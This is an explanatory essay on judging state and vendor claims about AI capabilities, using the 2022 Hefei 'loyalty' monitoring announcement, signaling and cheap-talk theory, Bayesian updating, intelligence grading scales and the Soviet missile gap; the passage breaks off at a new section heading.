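# Judging the credibility of state and vendor announcements of AI capabilities

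## The Hefei loyalty announcement and the terms needed to judge it

Governments, state laboratories and companies often announce AI abilities that outsiders cannot test. Such an announcement makes a capability claim, which is a statement that a system can do a stated task, at a stated level, under stated conditions. A complete claim might be that a program recognises drowsy drivers 90 times in 100, among adults filmed by a dashboard camera in daylight. Few announcements are that complete. An official deciding whether to buy or ban the technology, or a forecaster assessing a rival state's progress, usually has to work from a press release, a short video and other people's accounts of both.

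In the summer of 2022, a Chinese state research centre published a short announcement describing equipment that monitors Communist Party members while they study political material. Less than two weeks later, news sites abroad were writing about a machine that reads minds and measures loyalty. This is a useful first case because the retellings changed the announcement substantially and most of the original is gone.

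### What the centre published

The Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center is a research body in Anhui province, in eastern China. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the province set it up at the end of 2019, according to Kim's *"Measuring Communist Party Loyalty Scores with AI"... Video Released and Deleted*. Around the start of July 2022, the center released a short video and a text to mark July 1, the anniversary of the Communist Party's founding. The video was titled "The Smart Political Education Bar", according to Huang's (2022) Voice of America report, *China Boasts of 'Mind-reading' Artificial Intelligence that Supports 'AI-tocracy'*.

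Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty of ruling party* has the fullest English version of the text. The equipment combined readings of facial expressions, brain waves and skin conductance. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain waves, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). Skin conductance is how easily the skin carries a weak current, and it rises with sweating. In the video, a researcher takes a test at a screen and receives a score and an analysis. The scores covered "emotional identification" and "learning attentiveness", according to Biometric Update's *China develops face biometrics, AI tool to test Party member loyalty*. The centre said the equipment was for judging how party members respond to political lessons and for giving the organisers data to improve the lessons.

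Forty-three party members tried the equipment. Sheremet, in *China has created an artificial intelligence system that reads the thoughts*, retells a report in The Times of London and writes only that the centre invited them. Pollard, in *China Taps AI to Gauge ‘Loyalty’ of Party Members*, summarises the same report but says the 43 were on the institute's own research team, as does Biometric Update. If they were, they were trying a machine their own colleagues had built, on the occasion of a party anniversary, so they had every reason to look attentive, and some of them presumably knew what it measures. Such a trial can show that the equipment runs, but it gives very little idea of how strangers would score.

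The post soon disappeared from Weibo, the Chinese social media site. On Monday, July 4, Radio Free Asia could still find a text summary on the Internet Archive, but without the video or any data. No peer-reviewed study has backed up the claim, as Sankaran (2022) pointed out in *Scientists in China claim they developed AI to measure people's loyalty*. Huang links the deletion to an outcry among Chinese internet users, some of whom had written of "high-tech brainwashing". Song Da'an, a sociologist in Anhui, attributed it to political sensitivity. The centre gave no explanation. It did not answer Voice of America's calls and emails, and Radio Free Asia reached a recorded message. An institute might delete such a post whether its device worked, failed or never got past the demonstration, so the deletion provides almost no evidence about the device.

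Reports disagree on the date of the announcement. Radio Free Asia dates the Weibo upload to June 30, Huang dates the video to July 1, and Sheremet describes a detailed article that went online on July 1. The centre may have published two items a day apart, or the time difference between China and Washington, where Radio Free Asia is based, may explain the discrepancy. The disagreement is a reason for caution about the finer details of second-hand accounts, though the date has no bearing on whether the machine works.

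### How attention became mind-reading

The first foreign reports described the software differently in their headlines and in their text. Pollard's headline uses the word "loyalty", but the first sentence describes software that gauges how attentive members are to "thought and political education". Kim's headline mentions loyalty scores, but the text below it reports the centre's remark about how far members accept that education.

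The claim about lie detection changed as it was repeated. In the body of Radio Free Asia's story, Song, the sociologist, describes the technology as based on the polygraph, or lie detector, but the line under the headline attributes the claim to the institute. TweakTown, citing that story, then wrote that the developers had trained the AI to match lies caught by a polygraph with facial expressions, which Radio Free Asia had not reported. Weiss (2022), working from the same story, turned the claim into a "loyalty score" derived from lie-detector technology, though he also thought it highly unlikely that the tool could measure loyalty with any certainty.

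By July 9 Huang was using the phrase "mind-reading", in quotation marks, which appears in none of the passages that reporters translated from the centre's text. Towey, in *Researchers in China claim they have developed 'mind-reading' artificial intelligence*, widened the group being tested from party members to citizens. On July 11 Firstpost's *Chinese researchers claim to have made AI systems that can 'read minds'* (2022) said the researchers claimed a system "capable of reading one's thoughts". ZME Science quoted a line from the video about strengthening members' determination to follow the party, but inserted "The loyalty test would" in brackets before it, adding a subject that the centre had not supplied.

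Each writer in this chain changed the previous version slightly, so nobody had to invent much. An analyst should not count the articles as separate evidence, because nearly all of them go back to Radio Free Asia, The Times or The Telegraph, and those three relied on material from a single institute, whose statement has not been verified.

### Whether the centre claimed to measure loyalty

None of these reports prints the Chinese text, so what the device was said to measure has to be worked out by comparing translations. In Radio Free Asia's translation, the device ascertains levels of "concentration, recognition and mastery" of political education. SlashGear's *The Chinese Government Claims That Its AI Can Read Minds*, which draws on The Telegraph, has "the level of acceptance". Sheremet's version, from The Times, has the extent to which members "perceive political information".

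Any teacher might want to know about students' concentration and mastery. "Recognition" is harder to interpret, because it could mean that a viewer takes in the lesson or agrees with it. "Acceptance" and the "emotional identification" score in the video both suggest agreement. The centre therefore probably did claim to detect how far viewers agreed with the lesson during it, in addition to their attention.

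The other disputed phrase concerns gratitude to the party, listening to it and following it. Radio Free Asia presents this attitude as what the device measures, while Huang, Sheremet, Biometric Update and SlashGear all present it as what the technology is meant to strengthen. The second reading seems more likely to be right, because Radio Free Asia's sentence is a paraphrase containing only a fragment of quotation, which makes it weaker evidence on this point. The word "loyalty" does not appear in any passage the reports quote from the centre.

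Cooperman (2022), in *Loyalty Tests*, treats the centre's language as a euphemism. This reading has some merit, because a party that wants gratitude and obedience, and whose researchers try to record emotional assent to its teaching, wants something close to loyalty. But this is an argument about what the centre's patrons want, and "loyalty" overstates what the device measured, even by the centre's own description. The best-supported account is that the centre claimed to measure attention, learning and acceptance during a lesson, and hoped the lessons would make members more loyal.

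### Five things an announcement may assert

Even this narrower version mixes very different kinds of claims. A state or vendor may be announcing an intention (it wants to do this), a prototype (it has built something that runs), a test score (its system got a certain number of known cases right), a system in use (people outside the laboratory rely on it) or an effect in the world (something changed because of it). Readers can easily mistake proof of one for proof of the next.

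The evidence for the intention is good, since the centre wrote it down. Demand for the product is also real. *China Communist Party tightens discipline and loyalty* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026, four years after the announcement, the party leadership resolved to vet and promote officials on their "party spirit", judged from their work, conduct, remarks, social contacts and family values. But demand does not show that anyone can supply the product, and an institute that publishes on the party's anniversary has reasons to sound devoted whatever the state of its engineering.

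A prototype very likely existed. Cameras, EEG caps and skin sensors are ordinary laboratory equipment, and any competent engineering group could connect them to a screen that displays a number. The video and the 43 participants are further evidence of a prototype. But they cannot show that the number meant anything, because a machine that displayed random scores after each lesson would have made an equally good video.

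Developers get a test score by running the machine on cases where they already know the answer and counting how often it is right. The score that the researcher in white received on the screen is the machine's output, not a test score. No report of the Hefei announcement contains a test score, and the figure of 43 is a count of people.

Even if there had been a figure, it would have come from one room and one group of people, and a system in use has to work in other rooms and with other people. None of the reports names a party branch that adopted the equipment. By contrast, the party's study app, Xuexi Qiangguo, is plainly in use, with 96.77 million users according to Sheremet. It awards points for reading articles and answering questions and tracks how long members spend on Xi Jinping's speeches, none of which involves mind-reading.

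The use of a system is not evidence that it is accurate either. Huang cites a report in a Chinese newspaper, The Paper, that a party school in Sichuan had developed a system called "Smart Red Cloud" as early as 2017, which could supposedly "calculate" members' loyalty from their reactions to political lessons. If that system worked, the Hefei device was no breakthrough. Otherwise, the school had put effort into a system that did not do what people said it did, and the word "calculate" is not evidence of accuracy. More recently, Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reported similar claims from a Beijing exhibition, where equipment firms showed cameras that they said measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation". Exhibiting the cameras shows that the firms hope to sell them, but not that the cameras work.

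The centre promised firmer devotion to the party. Showing that the equipment had this effect would require comparing members who studied with it against similar members who studied without it, and nobody has reported doing so. Hung Ching-fu, a Taiwanese political scientist whom Huang interviewed, expects people under AI surveillance to censor themselves or live in fear. Members who believe that a machine can detect their doubts may change their behaviour even if it cannot, so a change in behaviour would not prove that the device works.

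### Terms for the evidence

The Hefei device is an example of affect recognition, also called emotion recognition, which means inferring a person's emotional state from the face, voice, body or brain signals. Classroom cameras in the Chinese city of Hangzhou are used for the same purpose. According to Kim, they record expressions such as joy, sadness and anger to determine whether pupils are paying attention. This requires inferring a feeling from the face and then attention from the feeling, and either inference can be wrong. Research on faces and on brain signals is needed to judge how well each indicates emotion.

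Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A spelling test taken on a keyboard, for example, may partly measure typing skill. In the Hefei case, a secret critic of the party might listen closely to a speech by Xi to find its weak points, while a loyal member of forty years might doze off, having heard it all before. Even a perfect measure of attention would rank the critic above the loyal member, so using it as a loyalty score would misjudge both.

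To find such errors, developers need ground truth, the answer treated as correct when a system is trained or scored. If three people look at a photograph and agree that the woman in it is happy, "happy" becomes the ground truth for that photograph, even if she felt otherwise. Developers can get a decent ground truth for mastery of a lesson by giving the members an exam afterwards and checking whether the machine predicted their marks. No such exam exists for loyalty, because a disloyal member who values a career will give the loyal answers. It therefore matters whether the centre claimed to measure mastery or loyalty. Outsiders with access to the machine could quickly check a claim about mastery, but it isn't clear how anyone would check a claim about loyalty. The 43 participants would not help, since nothing in the reports suggests that any of them was known to be disloyal.

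A base rate is how common something is in a group before any test is applied. If 20 of the 1,000 party members in a district are disloyal, the base rate of disloyalty is 2 percent. A false positive is a case that a test flags wrongly, such as a loyal member whom the machine marks as disloyal because her face is blank after a bad night's sleep. If the machine wrongly flagged one loyal member in ten, it would produce 98 false positives among the district's 980 loyal members, nearly five times the number of disloyal members.

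## Why states and companies overstate, and how much an announcement proves

The Hefei centre stood to gain from its video whether or not the equipment worked. Most institutions that announce an AI ability are in the same position, which limits what outsiders can learn from their announcements. If a laboratory would publish the same text with or without a working machine, the text provides no evidence of whether the machine works.

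### Who gains from a claim

A state that persuades others it has an ability gets part of the benefit of having it. *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (Jervis, 1970) studies how states use accurate or inaccurate images to influence what others infer about them. Deterrence is the clearest case. If a navy announces that its software can find submarines in satellite pictures, a rival that believes the claim may keep its submarines in port, which gives the navy what it wanted even if the software has never found one.

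A government can use the same effect on its own people, since even a useless loyalty detector could keep party members quiet if they believed it worked. Prestige is another motive, especially for governments that cite technical progress as proof that they rule well.

Announcements attributed to "the state" usually come from a particular institution within it. The Hefei centre presumably depended on funding from the academy and the province that had founded it. A director in that position writes partly for whoever approves next year's budget. Foreign analysts may then read an attempt to win local support as a statement of national ability.

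Companies have reason to overstate to investors, customers and potential hires. Investors often have to value an AI company on what it might sell in future, so a claim about next year's model can help it raise money today. Customers who cannot test a product, such as a police force with no laboratory, buy largely on reputation. Good researchers like to join the company that seems to be ahead.

A company may want regulators to think its product is too modest to need rules, or so powerful that only a few licensed firms should build anything like it. It could tell investors that its software replaces an insurer's claims department and tell regulators that the software only assists one. An analyst who finds both statements can conclude that the company tailored at least one of them to its audience.

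States and companies also have good reasons to understate their capabilities. An intelligence service that can read a rival's messages keeps quiet, because the rival would change its codes if it knew. Governments may hide progress to avoid export controls or an arms race, and companies may do so to protect trade secrets, delay regulation or keep competitors from copying them. Loyalty detection gives its owner a reason to announce it, since it can deter only people who have heard of it, but also a reason to hide it, since it is better at catching people who haven't. A party with a real detector might well prefer to keep it secret, so another institute's silence is poor evidence that it doesn't have one.

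### What cheap talk can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs the sender no more to send if it is false than if it is true. Even an expensive film is cheap talk if the studio would charge the same to film a machine that doesn't work.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true value, never the exact value.

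Suppose a laboratory's true ability could be anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability. An analyst wants to estimate it correctly, while the laboratory wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. Exact reports would not last, because a laboratory at 50 would claim 60, the analyst would learn to subtract 10, and the laboratory would start claiming 70. Soon the analyst could learn nothing from the numbers.

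Two vague messages can remain credible, though. Suppose laboratories below 30 call themselves "promising" and those above 30 call themselves "leading". The analyst takes the middle of each range, so the estimate is 15 for "promising" and 65 for "leading". A laboratory at exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it has no preference. One at 20 would like an estimate of 30 and does better with "promising", since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. Each laboratory therefore picks the word for its own range, and the analyst learns a little from it.

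The lower interval shrinks as the laboratory wants to inflate the estimate more. The boundary is at 30 if the laboratory wants an estimate 10 points too high, and at 10 if it wants one 20 points too high. Once it wants an estimate 25 points too high, the interval disappears and the analyst can learn nothing from the announcement, however it is worded.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a lecture on game theory, covers two extremes. A sender who wants the same outcome as the receiver can reveal everything and be believed. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the receiver learns nothing from the message. So the value of a statement about AI depends on its intended audience. Engineers who tell colleagues that a model fails on night-time footage are probably right, because those colleagues will have to fix it. The Hefei video was nearer the second extreme. If the centre wanted its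 patrons to think as highly of it as possible, whatever the truth, it had no reason to make a modest claim.

Real announcements often carry some penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A company's statement to its investors falls in between, because courts in many countries can punish a false one. A social media post about a machine that no outsider may examine is very close to cheap talk.

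When a seller could publish a verifiable result, its absence is also a reason for suspicion. A seller with a good test score and no reason to hide it would publish it, so buyers assume that a missing score is a bad one. The Hefei centre published no score, which counts against it a little. But this argument assumes that a score exists and that the centre has no other reason to keep it private, and neither is certain for a state laboratory.

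### Signals that are harder to fake

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explained how a sender can provide better evidence than a bare claim. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is and has to rely on things like education. A degree can be informative even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder or more expensive to finish. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* gives the general condition that sending the signal must be easier or less expensive for some types of sender than for others. A car warranty meets this condition because the maker of a reliable car expects to pay for few repairs, while the same warranty could ruin the maker of an unreliable one.

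For an AI laboratory the condition is a simple inequality. Let G be what the laboratory gains if people believe its claim. Some act, such as an open test, costs C₁ to a laboratory that has the ability and C₂ to one that lacks it. The act separates the two if

C₁ < G < C₂

Suppose being believed is worth $5 million to a laboratory that claims to have a working drowsiness detector. Letting a car maker test it on 500 unfamiliar drivers would cost the laboratory $1 million. A laboratory without a working detector might also lose $10 million in orders when the detector failed, so only a laboratory with a working one would agree to the test. A laboratory would spend $1 million on a film whether or not its detector worked, so a film wouldn't show that it does.

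Spending alone proves little about ability. A new data centre may cost billions of dollars, but a rich company can build one as easily with mediocre researchers as with good ones. The building is good evidence that the company is rich and serious, but little evidence that its models will do what the company says.

The timing of the cost matters too. Some costs fall at the start, whatever happens later, while others, such as a refund or a contract penalty, fall only if the claim fails. Accepting the second kind is usually better evidence of an ability, because whether the sender pays depends directly on whether the claim is true. The Hefei centre took no such risk. An outcry at home may have been why its post disappeared, but the complaint was that the machine was sinister, and nobody was in a position to judge whether it was accurate.

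Jervis had drawn a similar line in international politics, between signals and indices. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of the scholar, explains that an actor can send signals of its intentions "on the cheap". Indices of its expected behaviour are too costly for that, or too much a part of what the actor is. (Spence also writes about indices, but uses the word for attributes that a job applicant cannot change.)

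With AI, the best indices are usually things an institution does for its own purposes. If the party in Anhui stopped interviewing candidates for promotion and relied on the machine's scores, the party would suffer from any mistakes, so the decision would be strong evidence of what its officials believed. A company that runs its own accounts department on the model it sells gives similar evidence. But this is evidence of belief, and officials and managers can be wrong about what they have bought. An index also loses its value once the sender knows others are watching it. If foreign analysts start counting a laboratory's job advertisements, the laboratory can advertise posts it does not mean to fill.

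The political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues that perceptual biases, and the interests and habits of organisations, influence which indicators observers treat as credible. On this view, a state's political leaders and its intelligence services may read the same adversary differently. For example, a ministry that has just asked for money to match a Chinese programme might be quicker to believe the Hefei video than an agency that would have to explain why it had missed the programme.

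### Exaggeration in press releases

A good deal of overstatement may occur without anyone planning to deceive. The best measurements come from health research, where publicity can be compared with a published paper. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities, all issued in 2011, with the peer-reviewed papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed.

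The researchers counted anything that went further than the paper as exaggeration. They looked for stronger advice to readers, claims about humans drawn from work on animals or cells, and causal claims drawn from correlations. They graded causal claims on a seven-point scale. If a paper reported that wine drinkers had higher rates of cancer, and the press release stated that wine increases the risk of cancer, the release ranked higher on the scale than the paper.

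Between 33 and 40 percent of the university press releases exaggerated, depending on the type of claim, and news stories usually repeated the exaggeration. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81 percent of the stories did too, compared with 18 percent when the release had kept to the paper. Much of the hype that readers blame on journalists was therefore already in the releases.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the study on 348 releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015 (*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, 2019). The table gives both sets of results.

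| Type of exaggeration | Years | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims from correlations | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Human claims from animal or cell studies | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |
| Advice to readers | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
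| | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |

The link between releases and news held up for causal claims and for claims about humans, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice was faulty. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer sensibly added a warning not to eat too much, the coders had to count the warning as exaggeration.

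Some universities had apparently overstated their findings by describing animal research in human terms, because they did not want to reveal that they kept animals. Many of them had since promised to be more open, which may help explain the fall in claims about humans.

Both studies are observational, so they cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. The press officer and the journalist might each exaggerate independently because the paper's topic is exciting. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices and 312 releases, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. They suggested wording that matched the evidence for some releases, an explicit statement about cause and effect for others, and both for the rest of the treatment group. The control group got a trivial change of wording, such as "drink"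 for "beverage".

Headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of news stories when the researchers had tried to correct the wording of the press release, and in 52 percent when they hadn't. The trial had little chance of finding a larger difference, because press offices could reject the suggestions and many releases in the control group were already careful. When Adams and colleagues sorted the releases by their final wording, the figures were 60 percent for the careful releases and 32 percent for the others. That comparison was not randomised, and the true effect could lie anywhere between 4 and 28 percentage points.

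Exaggeration did not clearly increase news coverage, either. In the trial, 55 percent of releases got coverage whether or not the researchers had tried to correct the claims in them. Sumner and colleagues had also found no significant gain in coverage from exaggerating. A Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues describe did find one, with exaggerated releases about 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. Perhaps the two countries differ. Even if exaggeration doesn't increase coverage, press officers may still use it because they believe it does.

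Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mostly responsible, who help draft and approve the releases, and blame competition between universities for the pressure to overstate. The habit may not be hard to change. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that causal overstatement fell from 28 percent of releases in early 2014 to 13 percent in early 2015, just after the original study came out. But a similar measure for 2011 gave 19 percent, so the 2014 figure may have been unusually high.

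These percentages describe British universities and can't be carried over to AI announcements, such as those from a Chinese state laboratory. The inflation the studies measured was also fairly mild, mostly changing "may" to "does". But the universities inflated claims that any reader could check against a published paper. Institutions that announce results without a paper are unlikely to be more careful.

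### What an announcement does to a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability given to a claim before the new evidence, and the prior odds are calculated from it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds.

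Take the claim that the Hefei device can sort loyal party members from disloyal ones, and suppose that an analyst gives it a prior of 2 percent. (This is a probability about the machine. It has nothing to do with how many members are disloyal.) If the device worked, the centre would very probably announce it, say with a probability of 0.9. If it didn't work, the centre might still have a prototype to film and an anniversary to mark, so the analyst puts the probability of an announcement at 0.6. All three numbers are only illustrations. The calculation is:

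- prior odds: 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204
- likelihood ratio: 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5
- posterior odds: 0.0204 × 1.5 = 0.0306
- posterior probability: 0.0306 ÷ 1.0306, or about 3 percent

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 institutes in the same situation, 20 have a working device, and 18 of those announce it. Of the 980 that don't have one, 588 announce one anyway. So 18 of the 606 announcements are true.

Even 1.5 may be too high, because we might expect an institute with a real loyalty detector to use the word "loyalty". An analyst who thinks that institutes will announce anything can set both probabilities to 0.9. The ratio is then 1, so the announcement doesn't change the analyst's estimate.

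The ratio rises when a false claim would damage the institute making it or be quickly exposed, because fewer institutes without the ability would then risk making one. The next table keeps the prior at 2 percent and the probability of a true announcement at 0.9, and changes only the probability of a false one.

| What the institute puts at risk | Probability of announcing if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
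|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3% |
| Some embarrassment, if a rival checks | 0.3 | 3 | 6% |
| A contract, if the buyer's trial fails | 0.1 | 9 | 16% |
| Near-certain public exposure within weeks | 0.01 | 90 | 65% |

The last row is a little too optimistic, since an institute with a working device might also avoid such a public test, perhaps to protect its secrets. If only 30 percent of such institutes would accept the risk, the ratio drops from 90 to 30 and the posterior drops from 65 to 38 percent, which is still far above the prior of 2 percent.

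The formula also shows the error of counting retellings as separate evidence. Suppose ten news sites repeat the Hefei story and the analyst multiplies by 1.5 for each. The combined ratio is about 58, and the probability rises from 2 percent to 54 percent, though no one has learned anything new about the machine. If all ten stories depend on the same post, the analyst should multiply by 1.5 only once.

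The same video can be strong evidence for a weaker claim. An institute with no equipment would have had to fake the whole film, and the probability of its doing so might be 0.05. For the claim that a prototype existed, the ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, and an analyst who began at 50 percent should end at about 95 percent.

The same calculation applies to silence. In the first set of numbers, the probability of silence is 0.1 if an institute has the device and 0.4 if it doesn't. The ratio is therefore 0.25, and silence lowers the probability that the institute has the device from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. But those numbers assume that the institute wants to boast. If it would rather keep a working device secret, the probability of silence might be 0.8 with the device and 0.9 without it. The ratio is then 0.89, and the probability that it has the device falls only to 1.8 percent.

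### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services had their own method for weighing reports long before most analysts used Bayes' rule. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. Under this system, the Admiralty code, an analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, lists the labels that the US Army used at the time:

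| Reliability of the source | Accuracy of the information |
|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | 1: Confirmed by other sources |
| B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
| D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtfully true |
| E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| F: Reliability cannot be judged | 6: Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record. The number depends on how well the report fits with everything else the analyst knows. The two are kept separate because a source's record doesn't determine whether a particular report is true.

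The Hefei story shows why this is useful. Radio Free Asia might get a B as the source for the statement that the centre posted a certain text, and the statement itself might get a 1 or a 2 because other outlets also saw material from the centre. The claim that the machine can detect loyalty comes from the centre, and nobody outside seems to know the centre's record on such claims. The centre should therefore get an F, and the claim perhaps a 5. An analyst who applied the news report's B2 to the claim about the machine would be giving the centre credit for Radio Free Asia's reporting.

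The label "confirmed by other sources" can mislead in the same way if the other sources all copied the first. Samet raises the related question of what a rater should do when a few sources agree on something highly improbable.

Analysts struggle to keep the two scales apart. Samet describes an earlier study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of an army field exercise, in which 87 percent of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and B2 alone made up 74 percent. Some matching is natural, because good sources tend to send good information, but it is unlikely that three-quarters of all reports deserved the same grade. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, suggest that B2 is a safe choice for the rater because it is favourable without sounding overconfident.

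In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their school's official answer about 15 percent of the time on reliability and 49 percent on accuracy. A flow chart of simple questions did not improve their ratings.

Samet tested 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence course, in two sessions two weeks apart. Only about a quarter treated reliability and accuracy as independent. The rest assumed that a report with a good letter for reliability would have a good number for accuracy. When the captains judged whether a report was true, the number influenced them much more than the letter.

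The captains also had to say what probability each grade stood for. Their answers varied widely, so one officer's "probably true" could mean something quite different to a colleague. Samet calls each captain's own answers relatively consistent. That may overstate it a little, because about a third of the comparisons between two of the tasks were tied or contradictory. Of the 49 officers who attended both sessions, Samet had already excluded 12 for incoherent answers.

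Samet proposed replacing the pair of grades with a single probability that the report is true, taking the source's record into account. This is close to what Bayes' rule does, and someone can later check the probabilities against what happened. Irwin and Mandel argue that existing methods hide an analyst's subjective judgment when they should guide it. They want flexible guidelines that suit the context instead of one rigid scale for everything. The two ideas seem compatible, since an analyst can follow guidelines suited to AI claims and still finish with a probability.

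Using several raters may also help. In *Better Together*, a study of American standards for intelligence reports, 15 people graded the reasoning in 64 reports on made-up problems. Individual raters were unreliable even after training, but their combined grades had good to excellent reliability. *Better Together* recommends groups of at least three. Its raters graded finished reports and did not use the Admiralty code, so the benefit for grading sources is likely but untested there. To try this on the Hefei claim, an office could have three analysts each write down their prior and their two announcement probabilities before seeing the others' figures.

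## The record of state announcements, from Soviet missiles to Japan's Fifth Generation computers

An analyst choosing a prior for a state's claim will want to know how earlier claims turned out. The best-documented cases come from the Cold War and from Japanese computing in the 1980s. Some of the announcements were true and one was a bluff. Japan announced a fairly honest research plan, yet it helped persuade American and European governments to fund large programmes of their own.

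### Two true Soviet announcements in 1957

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. American intelligence could check this quickly. Three weeks earlier, a U-2 spy plane had photographed a missile range near Tyuratam, Kazakhstan, from a distance, and two days after the announcement another U-2 flew directly over it. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of essays and documents, American analysts believed that the missile had flown from Tyuratam to the Kamchatka Peninsula, near the Pacific.

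The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4. Radio amateurs in many countries could pick up its signal, so checking the launch did not require a spy plane. Anyone who had dismissed Soviet statements as propaganda would have been wrong for the second time in six weeks. The US government responded with student aid and new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes.

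The test succeeded, but the rocket, which Western analysts called the SS-6, made a poor weapon. Its fuel was so cold that crews could not store it in the missile for long, and each launch site needed an enormous amount of equipment. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-6 at only one operational location. The announcement was true of a prototype, but many Americans later treated it as evidence of a system in use.

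### Khrushchev's boasts and the missile gap

On February 5, 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles" and could strike an aggressor anywhere in the world. He had made similar boasts before. In an essay that Bird and Bird reprint, the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter describe how the agency dealt with these statements. Roland Inlow's missile branch found only limited new evidence of Soviet progress that winter. In June, Inlow and his colleague Edward Proctor nevertheless accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

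The pace of testing suggested a more modest programme. By November 1958 the Soviet Union had made 10 test launches from Tyuratam, and a panel of missile experts expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, it learned of only 15. The experts concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, but still thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

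In February 1960 the intelligence agencies approved a joint forecast of how many missiles the Soviet Union would have on launchers. The Air Force expected faster growth in later years and added its own figures. The last row shows the actual number of launchers, according to later analysis.

| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
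| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Khrushchev was only partly to blame. Parkinson and Potter think the analysts' main error was to assume that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely because it kept testing the missile. The analysts did not know that Moscow, which already had two newer missiles in development, had decided to build few SS-6s.

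Domestic interests made the error harder to correct. In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a forecast for mid-1963, so they printed three. The Air Force expected 700 missiles, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. Bird and Bird remark that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to gain from a large Soviet threat. But even the lowest forecast was more than twice the true number, so self-interest can't explain all the error.

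A defence secretary told Congress that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. When Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, gave the Senate a less alarming forecast in January 1960, senators demanded to know why the agencies had changed how they measured the threat.

By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. The Air Force argued that the other agencies were missing the evidence. Inlow reasoned from American experience that deploying 500 missiles might take as many as 500,000 construction workers, and that so much activity would have left signs.

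Neither side could win this argument while large parts of the country remained unphotographed. Suppose the Soviet Union had ten launch sites scattered at random. Photographs of a tenth of the possible area would miss all ten about 35 percent of the time, so an empty search would prove little. Photographs of half the area would miss all ten only about once in 1,000 times. (This assumes that analysts recognise a site when they see one, which wasn't always true of the early pictures.)

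The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended on May 1, 1960, when Soviet forces shot down one of the planes. That August, a CORONA satellite brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. His testimony would not have been enough alone, but the photographs increasingly supported it. By early September a panel of experts put the number of working Soviet launch pads at no more than 25, and on September 21 the US intelligence agencies issued a much lower estimate of Soviet missile strength. The gap in 1961 was in favour of the United States, which had deployed its first ICBMs in 1959.

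### The Soviet plan for a computer-run economy

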